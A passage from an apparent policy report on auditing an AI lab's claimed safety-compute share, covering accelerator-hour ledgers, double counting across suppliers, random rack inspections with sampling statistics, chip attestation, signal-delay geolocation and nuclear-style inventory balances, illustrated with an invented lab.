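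Each accelerator-hour in the ledger has one claimant and one purpose. Software can enforce this by sorting the lines by serial number and start time. If a line starts before the previous line for the same device ends, the software should reject the new line until somebody resolves the overlap. The lines for each device should also leave no gaps. An accelerator present for a whole 90-day quarter has 2,160 hours to account for. Hours nobody has labelled get the purpose "unassigned", which keeps them in the company's total and out of its safety figure.

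Some accelerators can run several jobs at once, and the newer Nvidia data-centre chips can split into as many as seven parts. The ledger can record the parts as fractions of an hour, as long as the fractions add up to no more than one hour. The same method works for monitoring that shares a chip with customer service.

Machines move and break, so the ledger keeper also needs rules for changes.

| Event | What the ledger keeper enters |
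|---|---|
| Subletting | Ends the old holder's line at the handover and starts one for the new holder, with the same owner |
| Failure | Ends the line when the machine leaves service |
| Replacement | Starts a line under the new serial number once the new machine passes its tests |
| Sale | Ends the line and starts another with the new owner, and with the same holder if the lease continues |
| Change of purpose | Ends the line and starts another with the new purpose |
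| Gift of hours | Names the recipient as holder and whichever side has the agreed credit as claimant |

A repaired chip may return to service in another building, and its serial number lets an auditor follow it there. If the ledger's keeper finds a mistake, they should add a dated correction and leave the original line visible. Otherwise, a company could go back in June and relabel March's development hours as safety hours without leaving a record of the change.

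Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a related record, a registry of what a data centre's chips did, to help rule out forbidden training runs. Once verifiers had confirmed the entries, the operator could show that too few chip-hours were left unaccounted for to complete such a run. Unexplained hours also matter when verifying a safety share, since they could have gone to development.

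A company could shrink that remainder by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. If a safety job needed 1,000 hours and the company enters 1,500, the other 500 are free for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a check:

hours accounted for = operations the job required ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × share of the peak it can sustain)

The verifier deliberately assumes that the chip runs fast, so it credits each job with as few hours as possible. This makes it harder to pad a claim, but it also undercounts the hours of honest researchers, whose experimental code often runs slowly. An auditor should probably use the estimate to decide which jobs to ask about, not to subtract hours from the claim.

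### Pools without fixed machines

For a pool of interchangeable machines, the ledger can record each tenant's machine-hours without naming particular machines, and cap the total at the hours the pool can supply. Heim and colleagues describe a rented cluster similarly. They multiply its computing power by the customer's access time to get a "compute budget", which the customer divides among jobs.

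The pool of 10,000 accelerators has 21.6 million accelerator-hours in a 90-day quarter. Reservations for 8,000 and 4,000 accelerators total 25.92 million, 4.32 million more than the pool has. If the contracts give neither lab priority, the simplest solution is to reduce both reservations in proportion, to 14.4 million and 7.2 million hours.

The cap has to apply to every hour as well as to the quarter. Suppose the two labs together claim 12,000 accelerators on weekdays and 5,000 at weekends. In a quarter with 64 weekdays, they would claim about 21.55 million hours and stay just under the quarterly cap, even though 2,000 of the machines they claimed every weekday didn't exist.

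The ledger keeper still needs the serial number of every machine in the pool. Otherwise the cloud company could count a machine towards the pool and also rent it out as a dedicated server. The cap should fall whenever machines leave the pool for repair. A company that runs its own accelerators as one shared pool can use the same method to track hours by purpose, with the safety team, the product teams and everyone else drawing from a single capped total.

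### 6,000 machines on two lists

After the auditor removed the servers that had not arrived, the invented Example Lab's claim stood at 36,000 safety accelerators out of 196,000, or 18.4%. So far the auditor has checked each supplier's list separately. When the auditor puts all the serial numbers into one ledger, 6,000 of them appear twice, once on cloud company P's list and once on rental company N's.

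P had run short of machines, so it rented 6,000 from N and rented them on to the fictional lab. N's list includes every machine it runs for the lab, whoever pays the rent, so these 6,000 were on both N's list and P's, and the lab had labelled them as safety capacity on both. The earlier check had confirmed that the lab paid N every month, but not how many machines the rent covered. The lab pays N for 44,000 machines, and P pays N for the other 6,000.

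| Field | Before, from P's list | Before, from N's list | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | N-44001 to N-50000 | N-44001 to N-50000 | N-44001 to N-50000 |
| Site | N's data centre, hall 4 | N's data centre, hall 4 | N's data centre, hall 4 |
| Owner | P | N | N |
| Holder | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Claimant | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Purpose | Safety | Safety | Safety |
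| Start and end | Days 1 to 90 | Days 1 to 90 | Days 1 to 90 |
| Evidence | P's list | N's list | Both lists, and the lease between N and P |
| Accelerator-hours | 12.96 million | 12.96 million | 12.96 million |

One line stays because the machines are real and the hypothetical lab rents them. Removing the other line lowers both the safety figure and the total by 6,000 accelerators.

| Source | All, before | Safety, before | All, after | Safety, after |
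|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 76,000 | 11,000 | 76,000 | 11,000 |
| Rented from P | 70,000 | 15,000 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| Rented directly from N | 50,000 | 10,000 | 44,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 196,000 | 36,000 | 190,000 | 30,000 |
| Safety share | | 18.4% | | 15.8% |

If the duplicates had been product machines, removing them would have raised the invented lab's share to 18.9% (36,000 of 190,000). The auditor found the duplicates only because both suppliers used the chip maker's serial numbers. If P had listed the machines under its own inventory tags, the auditor would have found no match when sorting the list, so the ledger should accept only the chip maker's serial numbers as device identifiers.

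### Energy certificates

Electricity companies have had this problem for much longer. Nobody can tell whether the power in a socket came from a wind farm, so registries issue a certificate for each unit of renewable electricity, and whoever holds the certificate may claim the unit. In the EU, Article 19 of the 2018 renewable energy directive, *Guarantees of origin for energy from renewable sources*, allows at most one certificate for each megawatt-hour. Each certificate lists a unique number, the dates of production, and the location and capacity of the plant. A company cancels a certificate when it makes its claim, so nobody can use it again. American registries call this retirement. Under Xpansiv's *NAR Operating Procedures* (2026), the rules of one North American registry, the holder of an active certificate can trade, transfer, export or retire it.

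The bodies that supervise European energy certificates must be independent of energy companies, and no two may cover the same area. A compute ledger would need the same arrangement, because two ledgers could each record a machine once and so count it twice between them. In California, electricity suppliers must authorise the registry to send records of retired certificates directly to the regulator, according to the California Energy Commission's *WREGIS Reporting Guidance* (2026). A ledger keeper could likewise send the totals directly to the auditor, so the AI company could not edit them on the way.

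Energy rules also restrict what a seller can say in public. In its guidance *Renewable energy claims* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), the US Federal Trade Commission gives the example of a toy maker with solar panels on its roof. If the toy maker sells the certificates for all its solar power, it may not call its plant solar-powered, even if it uses the electricity. It also may not advertise that it "hosts" a renewable power facility, because customers would think it uses the energy. It may say, "We generate renewable energy, but sell all of it to others." A cloud company could say something similar about accelerators that its tenants use for safety research.

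The closest precedent for a compulsory safety share is a Wisconsin rule. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Double-counting prohibited* bars an electricity provider that sells renewable energy or its certificate at wholesale from also using it to meet the provider's own legal minimum.

Iceland shows how a system of this kind can fail. The country produces a lot of renewable electricity, and *Assessing Iceland's Guarantees of Origin* (2023), by the national energy authority, Orkustofnun, notes that its producers export most of their certificates. According to the Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB, 2023), which connects Europe's national registries, some large power users in Iceland still claimed on their websites and elsewhere that they ran on renewable energy, although foreign buyers had the certificates. AIB suspended exports of Icelandic certificates in April 2023, conditionally lifted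 the suspension in June, and decided in November not to reinstate it (AIB, *Press releases*).

Industry Decarbonization's *The Trouble with European Green Electricity Certificates* recounts that Flanders and the Netherlands had already temporarily banned Icelandic certificates in 2012 over the same concern. More recently, the Plugged In podcast episode *Is Norway enabling GO double counting?* discussed whether new government guidance in Norway, the largest exporter, had made double counting possible.

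The Icelandic users were making claims on websites, where registry software can't reject a duplicate. A compute ledger would have the same weakness unless its members also agreed by contract to make only public claims that the ledger supported. Penalties should fall on whoever makes the false claim. AIB could act only against the Icelandic registry, so its suspension stopped producers from exporting certificates, even though their customers had made the disputed claims. Landsvirkjun's *AIB permanently lifts ban on Icelandic Guarantees of Origin (GO) certificates* gives one producer's complaints of serious financial effects and poor governance of the market.

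### Carbon credits between countries

Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, one country can pay for an emissions cut in another and count it towards its own target. To prevent both from counting the cut, each makes a "corresponding adjustment" to the emissions it reports. Suppose country A cuts its emissions from 100 million tonnes to 90 million and sells the 10 million tonne cut to country B, which emits 50 million. A adds the 10 million back and reports 100 million, while B subtracts it and reports 40 million. The total reported is 140 million, which is what the two countries emitted. Without A's adjustment, the total would be 130 million.

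UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* (2021), the text put to the Glasgow climate meeting, reverses the signs for targets in other units, so the seller subtracts and the buyer adds. That version would suit compute. If Norway and the United States agreed to count the 50,000 American-owned accelerators for the United States, Norway would subtract them from its total and the United States would add them. The text also gives every traded cut a unique identifier and has the UN climate secretariat compare the reports of the countries involved.

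One weakness in the guidance is that a country whose target applies to a single year may adjust by its average yearly sales over the whole period. If it sells nothing for nine years and then 10 million tonnes in the tenth, which is its target year, it adds back only 1 million that year, while the buyer can subtract the full 10 million. The guidance includes a request for methods to measure how far yearly sales differ from the average. A compute ledger should apply each adjustment to the quarter in which the hours occurred, with no averaging.

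Slides by UNFCCC (2022) explain that countries may use certain credits for cuts made before 2021 towards their first targets, while the country that hosted the project makes no adjustment. The equivalent for compute would be to exempt contracts signed before the ledger began. That would be politically tempting, but it would leave machines out of the ledger for years because some of these contracts run so long.

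Countries have also argued about withdrawing permission for a sale. Before the COP29 climate summit in 2024, Carbon Market Watch's *COP29 briefing and recommendations on Article 6* (2024) recommended banning any change after a credit had changed hands. The summit adopted a more flexible rule which, according to Climate and Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024), lets countries change their permissions on terms they set beforehand, provided this doesn't cause double counting. A ledger for compute can use the stricter rule. Once a quarter closes, a donor that has given away the credit for its hours shouldn't be able to take it back.

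Article 6 looks weakest on enforcement. Critics quoted in Scoop's *COP29* complain that countries have no deadline for correcting inconsistent reports and face no clear penalties if they don't. The compute ledger needs a default rule for unresolved disputes. If two companies claim the same hours and can't agree, the hours should count towards neither company's safety figure and stay in both companies' totals until the dispute ends. This gives both companies a reason to settle quickly, but it counts the hours twice, so industry-wide figures should include them only once.

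### Machines pledged to several lenders

Lenders worry about double counting because a borrower can offer the same goods as security for several loans. In the United States, a lender protects itself by filing a notice under the borrower's name in a public registry, where a second lender can find it. If two lenders have a claim on the same machine, the one that filed first usually gets paid first. The second loan is still allowed, and may be sensible if the machine is worth more than the first loan.

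That approach can't work for safety hours, because once one claimant has counted an hour, nothing is left for a second. The notices are also often too vague for an audit, since a lender may describe its security only as all the borrower's equipment. The international registry for aircraft, set up under the Cape Town Convention of 2001, is a better model. It identifies each airframe and large engine by manufacturer, model and serial number, so a bank can search for a particular engine before it lends. A company about to rent accelerators for safety work could search a compute ledger in the same way.

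Records of this kind are only as reliable as their link to the physical goods. In 2014, banks discovered that a metals trader at the Chinese port of Qingdao had used duplicate and forged warehouse receipts to borrow from several lenders against the same metal.

Investigators at Qingdao could count what was in the warehouse, but accelerator-hours can't be counted after they have passed. If two labs claim the same machines for last March, an inspector who visits in June can confirm that the machines exist, but not who was running them in March. The supplier therefore has to enter the hours in the ledger as they are used, preferably every night.

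A ledger should also count safety hours only in the quarter in which they occur. A European energy certificate is valid for 12 months after the plant produces the electricity, so a company can use a windy month's certificates to cover a calm one. If a compute ledger worked like that, a lab could reserve idle machines for safety while it waited for its next training run, then use the saved hours to meet its safety target after moving every machine to the run.

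## Checking the machines on site

In the last step of the existence test, inspectors visit the data centre, pick machines from the ledger and check that each one is in its rack and works. The ledger for the invented Example Lab now lists 30,000 safety accelerators, with a serial number and rack position for each, but every entry came from the lab or one of its suppliers. Inspectors need to check only about 300 of the accelerators, provided they choose them at random.

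### Choosing what to inspect

The company should hand over its ledger, or publish a hash of it, before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could correct the entries for the chosen machines and leave the rest uncorrected. A computer then draws serial numbers at random from this version of the ledger. If the site manager picks the racks, or the inspectors walk down the nearest aisle, the inspectors can't calculate how likely they were to find a missing machine.

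The company needs notice of an inspection to arrange badges and an escort, but inspectors can wait until they are in the building to say which racks they want to see.

Inspectors should also visit all the company's sites on the same day, or as close to it as they can. A server with eight accelerators weighs about 130 kilograms, so a truck could carry dozens of them overnight. If the visits are a month apart, the company could move a machine from Texas to Ohio after the first count and have it counted again.

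The invented lab's safety machines are in three buildings. Its own data centre holds 11,000, P's holds 9,000, and N's holds 10,000, including the 6,000 that P rents from N. If each check takes ten minutes, 300 checks would take one pair of inspectors 50 hours, so two pairs in each building could finish in one long day.

### At the rack

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for checking that exported chips are where they should be, and most of it suits a compute audit. Before the visit, the company sends its inventory, rack map, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the escorts' credentials, compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the inventory, and confirm that the equipment works. They take photographs that record the time and place,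 and list every discrepancy in a report.

The accelerators are usually hidden inside closed servers. An inspector can read a server's label from the aisle and have the server's management software list the serial numbers of the accelerators inside. Opening a few servers to compare those numbers with the chips is a sensible extra check.

Serial numbers alone aren't enough, and inspectors have allegedly been misled as part of a smuggling scheme. A US indictment unsealed in March 2026 charged three men over the scheme (MCAC, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). One has since pleaded guilty, and another denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

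Each accelerator in the sample should therefore run a test computation while the inspector watches. The inspector types in a random number. The accelerator uses it to generate enough data to fill its memory, performs a long series of multiplications on it, and returns a short summary of the result. The inspector compares the summary with one from a trusted accelerator of the same model, running the same software so that rounding errors match. The server should be disconnected from the network during the test so that no other machine can supply the answer.

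A time limit helps establish the type of chip. Suppose the calculation takes 6,000 trillion operations and an H100 can sustain 600 trillion a second, about 60% of its peak. The H100 would finish in 10 seconds. An A100, whose peak is about 312 trillion a second, would need at least 19 seconds, so it would fail a 12-second limit. A chip faster than an H100 would pass, but its memory size and reported model should reveal the difference.

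The test takes very little computing time. If each check takes a server with eight accelerators out of service for half an hour, 300 checks use 1,200 accelerator-hours, compared with the 64.8 million the invented lab claims for safety over the quarter (30,000 accelerators for 2,160 hours). At $2 per accelerator-hour, the lost computing time costs $2,400. A check is more disruptive when the server is part of a large training job, because the other servers may have to wait for it. The operator can ask to finish the current step and save the job's progress first, while the inspector stays beside the machine.

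### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *f* of the listed machines is missing. A single random check finds a machine in place with probability 1 − *f*. If the inspectors make *n* checks, the chance that they find every machine in place is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one missing machine is therefore:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

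If 5% of machines are missing, 59 checks find at least one with a probability of just over 95%. If 1% are missing, the inspectors need about 300. The formula can be rearranged to give the number of checks needed for any target probability *c*:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

| Share of machines missing | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
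| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks an auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the fleet when the sample is a small part of it. Detecting a 1% gap takes about 300 checks whether the company lists 30,000 machines or a million, and detecting a gap a tenth as large takes about ten times as many. In a small hall the number falls, because inspectors who never check the same machine twice soon cover much of the list. With 500 machines and five missing, 225 checks are enough.

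If 300 checks find nothing missing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the machines are missing. If 1% or more were missing, all 300 checks would come back clean less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of clean checks approximates this limit, giving 1% for 300 checks and 3% for 100.

A single missing machine doesn't prove fraud, since it may be out for repair. The auditor should decide beforehand which explanations to accept, such as a repair record that predates the visit. If one of 300 sampled machines is missing without an acceptable explanation, the upper limit on the share of machines missing rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 470 of 30,000, and the inspectors should draw a larger sample.

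The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a missing machine. If it does so only with probability *d*, *f* becomes *f* × *d*. If checks work half the time, 300 of them have only a 78% chance of detecting a 1% gap, and inspectors would need about 600 to reach the 95% that 300 fully reliable checks would give.

### Whole racks and whole sites

Machines are often missing in groups, because companies install and remove them by the rack. This makes the inspection much less reliable if inspectors check every machine in a few racks to save walking, but not if they draw individual machines from the whole list.

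Suppose the fictional lab's 30,000 safety accelerators are supposed to fill 750 racks of 40, but eight of the racks are empty, so about 1% of the machines are missing. Inspectors who check every machine in eight random racks make 320 checks but have only about an 8% chance of choosing an empty rack. If each rack is either full or empty, they learn nothing more from the other 39 machines in a rack after finding the first.

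Real racks are rarely all full or all empty. Statisticians measure how alike the machines in a rack are with a number ρ, which is 0 if one machine tells the inspector nothing about its neighbours and 1 if it tells everything. With *m* checks in each rack, the sample is worth roughly this many independent checks:

effective checks = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

For 320 checks in groups of 40, a within-group correlation (ρ) of 1 leaves 8 effective checks, and even a ρ of 0.1 leaves only 65. Sixty-five checks are enough to detect a 5% gap but far too few to detect a 1% gap.

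The inspectors can instead choose 300 of the 750 racks at random and check one random machine in each. If eight racks are empty, they have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If the missing machines are scattered, this plan works at least as well as drawing 300 machines from the whole list. When racks hold different numbers of machines, a rack with twice as many should be twice as likely to be chosen.

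Sampling sites requires more caution than sampling machines because there are fewer sites. If a company claims ten equal sites and one is empty, inspectors who visit three at random have a 30% chance of choosing the empty one, however many machines they check at each site. They should visit every large site and divide the checks among sites in proportion to the number of machines. If a company has dozens of small sites, inspectors can visit a random selection each quarter. If they draw a new sample of 30% of the sites every quarter, they have a 76% chance of visiting a given empty site within a year.

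For the invented lab, this means 110 checks in its own data centre, 90 in P's and 100 in N's. The 1% limit applies only to the three buildings together. If every check in one building passes, about 3% of its machines could still be missing, so an auditor with doubts about N would need 300 checks there to get the limit for that building down to 1%.

### Between visits

An inspection shows that machines were present on one day, but the safety share is measured over a three-month quarter. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, address this by combining several measures. Owners register their chips, and inspectors check a random sample at each declared site. Cameras and guarded exits then help ensure that the chips stay there. They expect international inspectors would be more likely to install their own cameras,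 pointed at the chips, than to share the operator's.

They rate whether each measure is technically feasible and estimate how long it would take to design and implement, counting from late 2024.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors count chips and check identities | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
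| Secure identity for each chip | High | 1 to 3 years |
| Location from signal delay | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | High | 1 to 5 years |
| Chips that stop working after tampering | Medium | 1 to 5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings. They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an opponent that is a government with billions to spend and physical access to the chips. An AI company that wants to exaggerate its safety share is a weaker opponent, so an auditor could probably use imperfect chip security sooner than Scher and Thiergart suggest. Their main practical point, that access to the building can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, seems right for both kinds of opponent.

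Video visits are cheaper than sending inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe walkthroughs in which an auditor on a live video link tells a staff member which rack to walk to and which server to open. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, the auditor also makes unpredictable requests, such as asking the staff member to hold up a code. They rate video as moderately effective and physical inspection as highly effective. Video seems suitable for following up a discrepancy, but a poor replacement for the main count.

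Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby official post. They argue that this would add little to normal maintenance, citing a study of 1,056 GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. But removing 300 of 30,000 chips every quarter is 4% a year, about nine times that rate. The method also can't show that a chip was installed before the request arrived. It would suit a few chips at a remote site better than the full sample.

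### Signed answers from the chip

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or state. The manufacturer gives the device a private key, a secret number that should never leave the hardware. A matching public key lets anyone check the device's signatures without learning the secret. The manufacturer also issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to one of its devices.

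To check an accelerator, the auditor sends it a fresh random number. The device computes a hash of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the hash together with the random number. The auditor checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the manufacturer, and compares the hash with the one for approved firmware. Because the random number is new, a recording of an earlier answer won't work. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the same basic arrangement for the company's network switches, with certificates that lead back to its own certificate authority.

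A signed attestation from a powered-on chip is much harder to fake than a serial number on a sticker. Scher and Thiergart say that a determined opponent can defeat basic serial numbers, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them to screen machines before confirming with attestation. The auditor needs a list from the manufacturer that links the public key used to check each attestation to a serial number in the ledger.

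This check works only if the chip's private key stays secret, because anyone who extracted it could make another device pass as the chip. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's H100 has such a key but find it unclear how well the chip protects it, and they think existing chips probably aren't secure against the most capable governments. Tamper resistance makes extraction harder, for example with a case that destroys the chip when opened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that location hardware with strong tamper resistance still needs research and development. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer, which issues the certificates and sells chips to the companies under audit.

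Some rented machines don't give the customer access to attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes an alternative that uses small differences in response time across a chip's processing units. These differences form a pattern that can identify both the type of chip and the individual chip. An auditor who recorded the pattern on one visit could check for it on the next without the manufacturer's keys. The method gives weaker guarantees than a cryptographic key, and the paper recommends it for operators who cooperate.

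Attestation also doesn't establish where a chip is. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips over mobile networks, points out that Nvidia's attestation service checks the firmware and security mode but not the physical location. An inspector beside the disconnected server can confirm the chip's location.

### Estimating location from signal delay

When no inspector is present, the time a chip takes to answer can give a rough location. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

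greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within about 400 kilometres of the landmark. Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip should be where the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

A fast reply is evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the signal took a long route or that the operator delayed it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports experiments in which network timing placed one Nvidia GPU within 44 kilometres of its declared site and another within 270 kilometres. The second test used 167 landmarks and rejected all 11 false locations. Timing alone remains vulnerable to relays, according to the paper, so its method ties the reply to an individual chip.

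With an error of 44 kilometres, the method can distinguish Texas from Norway, but not two data centres in the same city. For a safety share, it is most useful between inspections, as a warning that machines have moved a long way. It only works on chips that are running and connected to a network, so it can't locate chips stored in a warehouse.

Cost isn't much of an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance. Both attribute their figures to the same study by Brass and Aarne, and it isn't clear why they differ. Even $12.5 million a year is less than 0.4% of the roughly $3.3 billion a year it would cost to rent the invented lab's 190,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each.

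### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that does some of this. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it before its release as an optional update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia made the software, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install an open-source program on their servers that sends an inventory and information about the chips' condition to a service Nvidia runs.

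In early November, Nvidia reportedly began requiring the tool for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. It was then voluntary for others, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool at all "neoclouds" (specialised firms that rent out its chips) outside the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but that the start date, affected chip generations and consequences of refusal are unknown.

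That is fewer than half the GPUs that Epoch AI lists at Colossus 1 alone. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Most of the GPUs at Colossus 1 are from the older Hopper generation, so the tool couldn't attest to them even if the operator installed it. It also doesn't cover Google's or Amazon's chips.

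Nvidia also visits customers to count chips, and plans to continue. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation on suspicion of diverting chips. An auditor can use such a count as evidence but shouldn't accept it in place of an inspection, because Nvidia has an interest in showing that its customers are honest.

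American law may soon require some form of checking. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version didn't force companies to add tracking technology or remote shut-off, and existing security practices could count towards compliance. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The bill would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

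The bill covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not help safety auditors check a data centre in Memphis or Texas. Inventory monitoring could still be valuable abroad if auditors could see the records, because a current list of chips is more useful to them than a location accurate to 44 kilometres.

### No machine missing

The inspectors visit the invented lab's three buildings on the same day and check 300 safety accelerators, one in each of 300 racks. Every serial number matches the ledger, and every accelerator completes the timed calculation. The lab's safety share stays at 15.8%, and the inspectors can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the 30,000 safety accelerators (300) are missing. If that many were missing, the share would be 15.7% (29,700 of 189,700).

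The inspectors haven't checked the fictional lab's other 160,000 accelerators. If a law also set a minimum share for customers, the lab would have a reason to list product machines that don't exist, so the inspectors should draw a second sample of 300 from the product machines on the ledger. None of these checks can find machines that the lab left off the ledger.

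## Finding capacity left out of the total

The invented Example Lab has 30,000 safety accelerators in a declared total of 190,000, or 15.8%. If a law required 20%, the lab could comply by moving another 8,000 accelerators to safety work. It could also appear to comply by leaving 40,000 product accelerators off the ledger and reporting 30,000 out of 150,000. The omission would cost the lab almost nothing, and even 3,000 more checks in the racks wouldn't reveal it, because the inspectors draw their sample from the ledger.

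A completeness test therefore starts from evidence that the company didn't prepare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes undeclared clusters inside known data centres from those at separate sites. The first kind is easier to find because inspectors are already in the building. They can pick racks from the floor plan and look up the serial numbers in the ledger. If a rack isn't in the ledger, it may belong to another tenant, but then the operator should have that tenant's contract. Like nuclear inspectors, they can also compare the building with its plans to check that they have seen every hall.

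Capacity at separate sites is harder to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald blame this partly on the agency's heavy reliance on inspecting individual facilities. The IAEA later began to use a much broader range of information about each country.

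For most purposes, an auditor only needs evidence that can reveal omissions large enough to change the safety share by one percentage point. At the invented lab, that would take about 13,000 undeclared accelerators that do no safety work, which would lower the share from 15.8% to 14.8%. A law that left only 5% of compute for development would require evidence that can reveal smaller omissions.

### The balance used for nuclear material

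Nuclear inspectors compare what a facility should have with what it does have:

unexplained difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a company starts the year with 1,000 accelerators, receives 400 and retires 100, it should have 1,300. If a count finds 1,250, the auditor has to ask what happened to the other 50.

The IAEA calls this difference "material unaccounted for". The *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* covers the initial report, stock change reports and material balance report that countries file to support the calculation. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, inspectors conclude by stating how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, and how accurate that figure is. They don't have to work out who took the material or why. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses the same subtraction but calls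 the result the "inventory difference". It also describes statistical tests that account for measurement errors.

Accelerators are easier to count than nuclear material. A plant that processes plutonium as a powder or liquid can't measure it perfectly, and some sticks to the pipes, so a small difference between the plant's records and its measurements may not mean that any is missing. Accelerators are separate units with serial numbers, so a difference of 50 corresponds to 50 particular accelerators, and the suppliers' lists should show which ones.

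In other ways, chips are harder to account for than nuclear material. A rented accelerator can leave a lab's stock without moving, because the lease has ended, whereas nuclear material leaves a plant's stock when somebody takes it away. The balance for a safety share therefore has to track the right to use machines as well as the machines themselves. Inspectors can also swab a surface for traces of uranium long after the material has gone, but a removed server leaves no such trace. An AI company may add half its fleet in a single year, so additions need much more attention than they would at an ordinary nuclear plant.

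The closing stock has to come from a count. If a company calculates it from the opening stock and the year's changes, the figures always balance, even when capacity has been left out. A count isn't enough if the company controls the other figures, because it could leave a lease out of both the additions and the closing stock and the figures would still balance. The auditor should therefore take the additions from suppliers, lenders and anyone else who had a reason to record them.

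A company can also exaggerate its removals, for example by reporting 5,000 accelerators as retired while still using them elsewhere. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests inspecting the facilities that destroy chips, to catch anyone diverting chips that are due to be destroyed. If the company reports that a lease has ended, the auditor can ask the landlord who uses the machines now.

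### How to catch a GPU

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how governments could enforce an international agreement on AI. They divide the work into three tasks: preventing monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips outside it. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that monitored facilities received the most attention. For each task, they then asked whether the methods would still work if the rules applied to ever smaller clusters.

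They expect monitoring of known facilities to hold up well, because inspectors can examine the chips and, as a last resort, a government can switch off the whole site. They are also fairly optimistic about tracking new chips, since production depends on few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the advanced logic chips and does most of the specialised packaging, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. They expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first, because a small cluster looks much like any other equipment in an ordinary building.

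The paper considers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. It also focuses mainly on a cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, whereas a safety share depends on the whole fleet. Twenty sites with 1,000 accelerators each might be no use for a forbidden training run, but together they would lower the invented lab's share by as much as one site with 20,000. Still, the paper's conclusion that chips are much easier to follow from the factory than to find afterwards seems right for an audit too. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres.

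### Sales records and registries

A chip maker's shipment list can include every serial number, so it could in principle reveal a single missing server, but each resale makes the chips harder to trace. Customers buy directly from Nvidia, from server makers, or from resellers, which a few large distributors supply. Avellar and Grunewald think it isn't feasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip. They rate the effectiveness of document checks alone as low, because even a moderately resourced cheat could forge the papers. Hidden capacity at a frontier lab should be easier to find, because the lab would struggle to get tens of thousands of accelerators from small resellers without anyone noticing.

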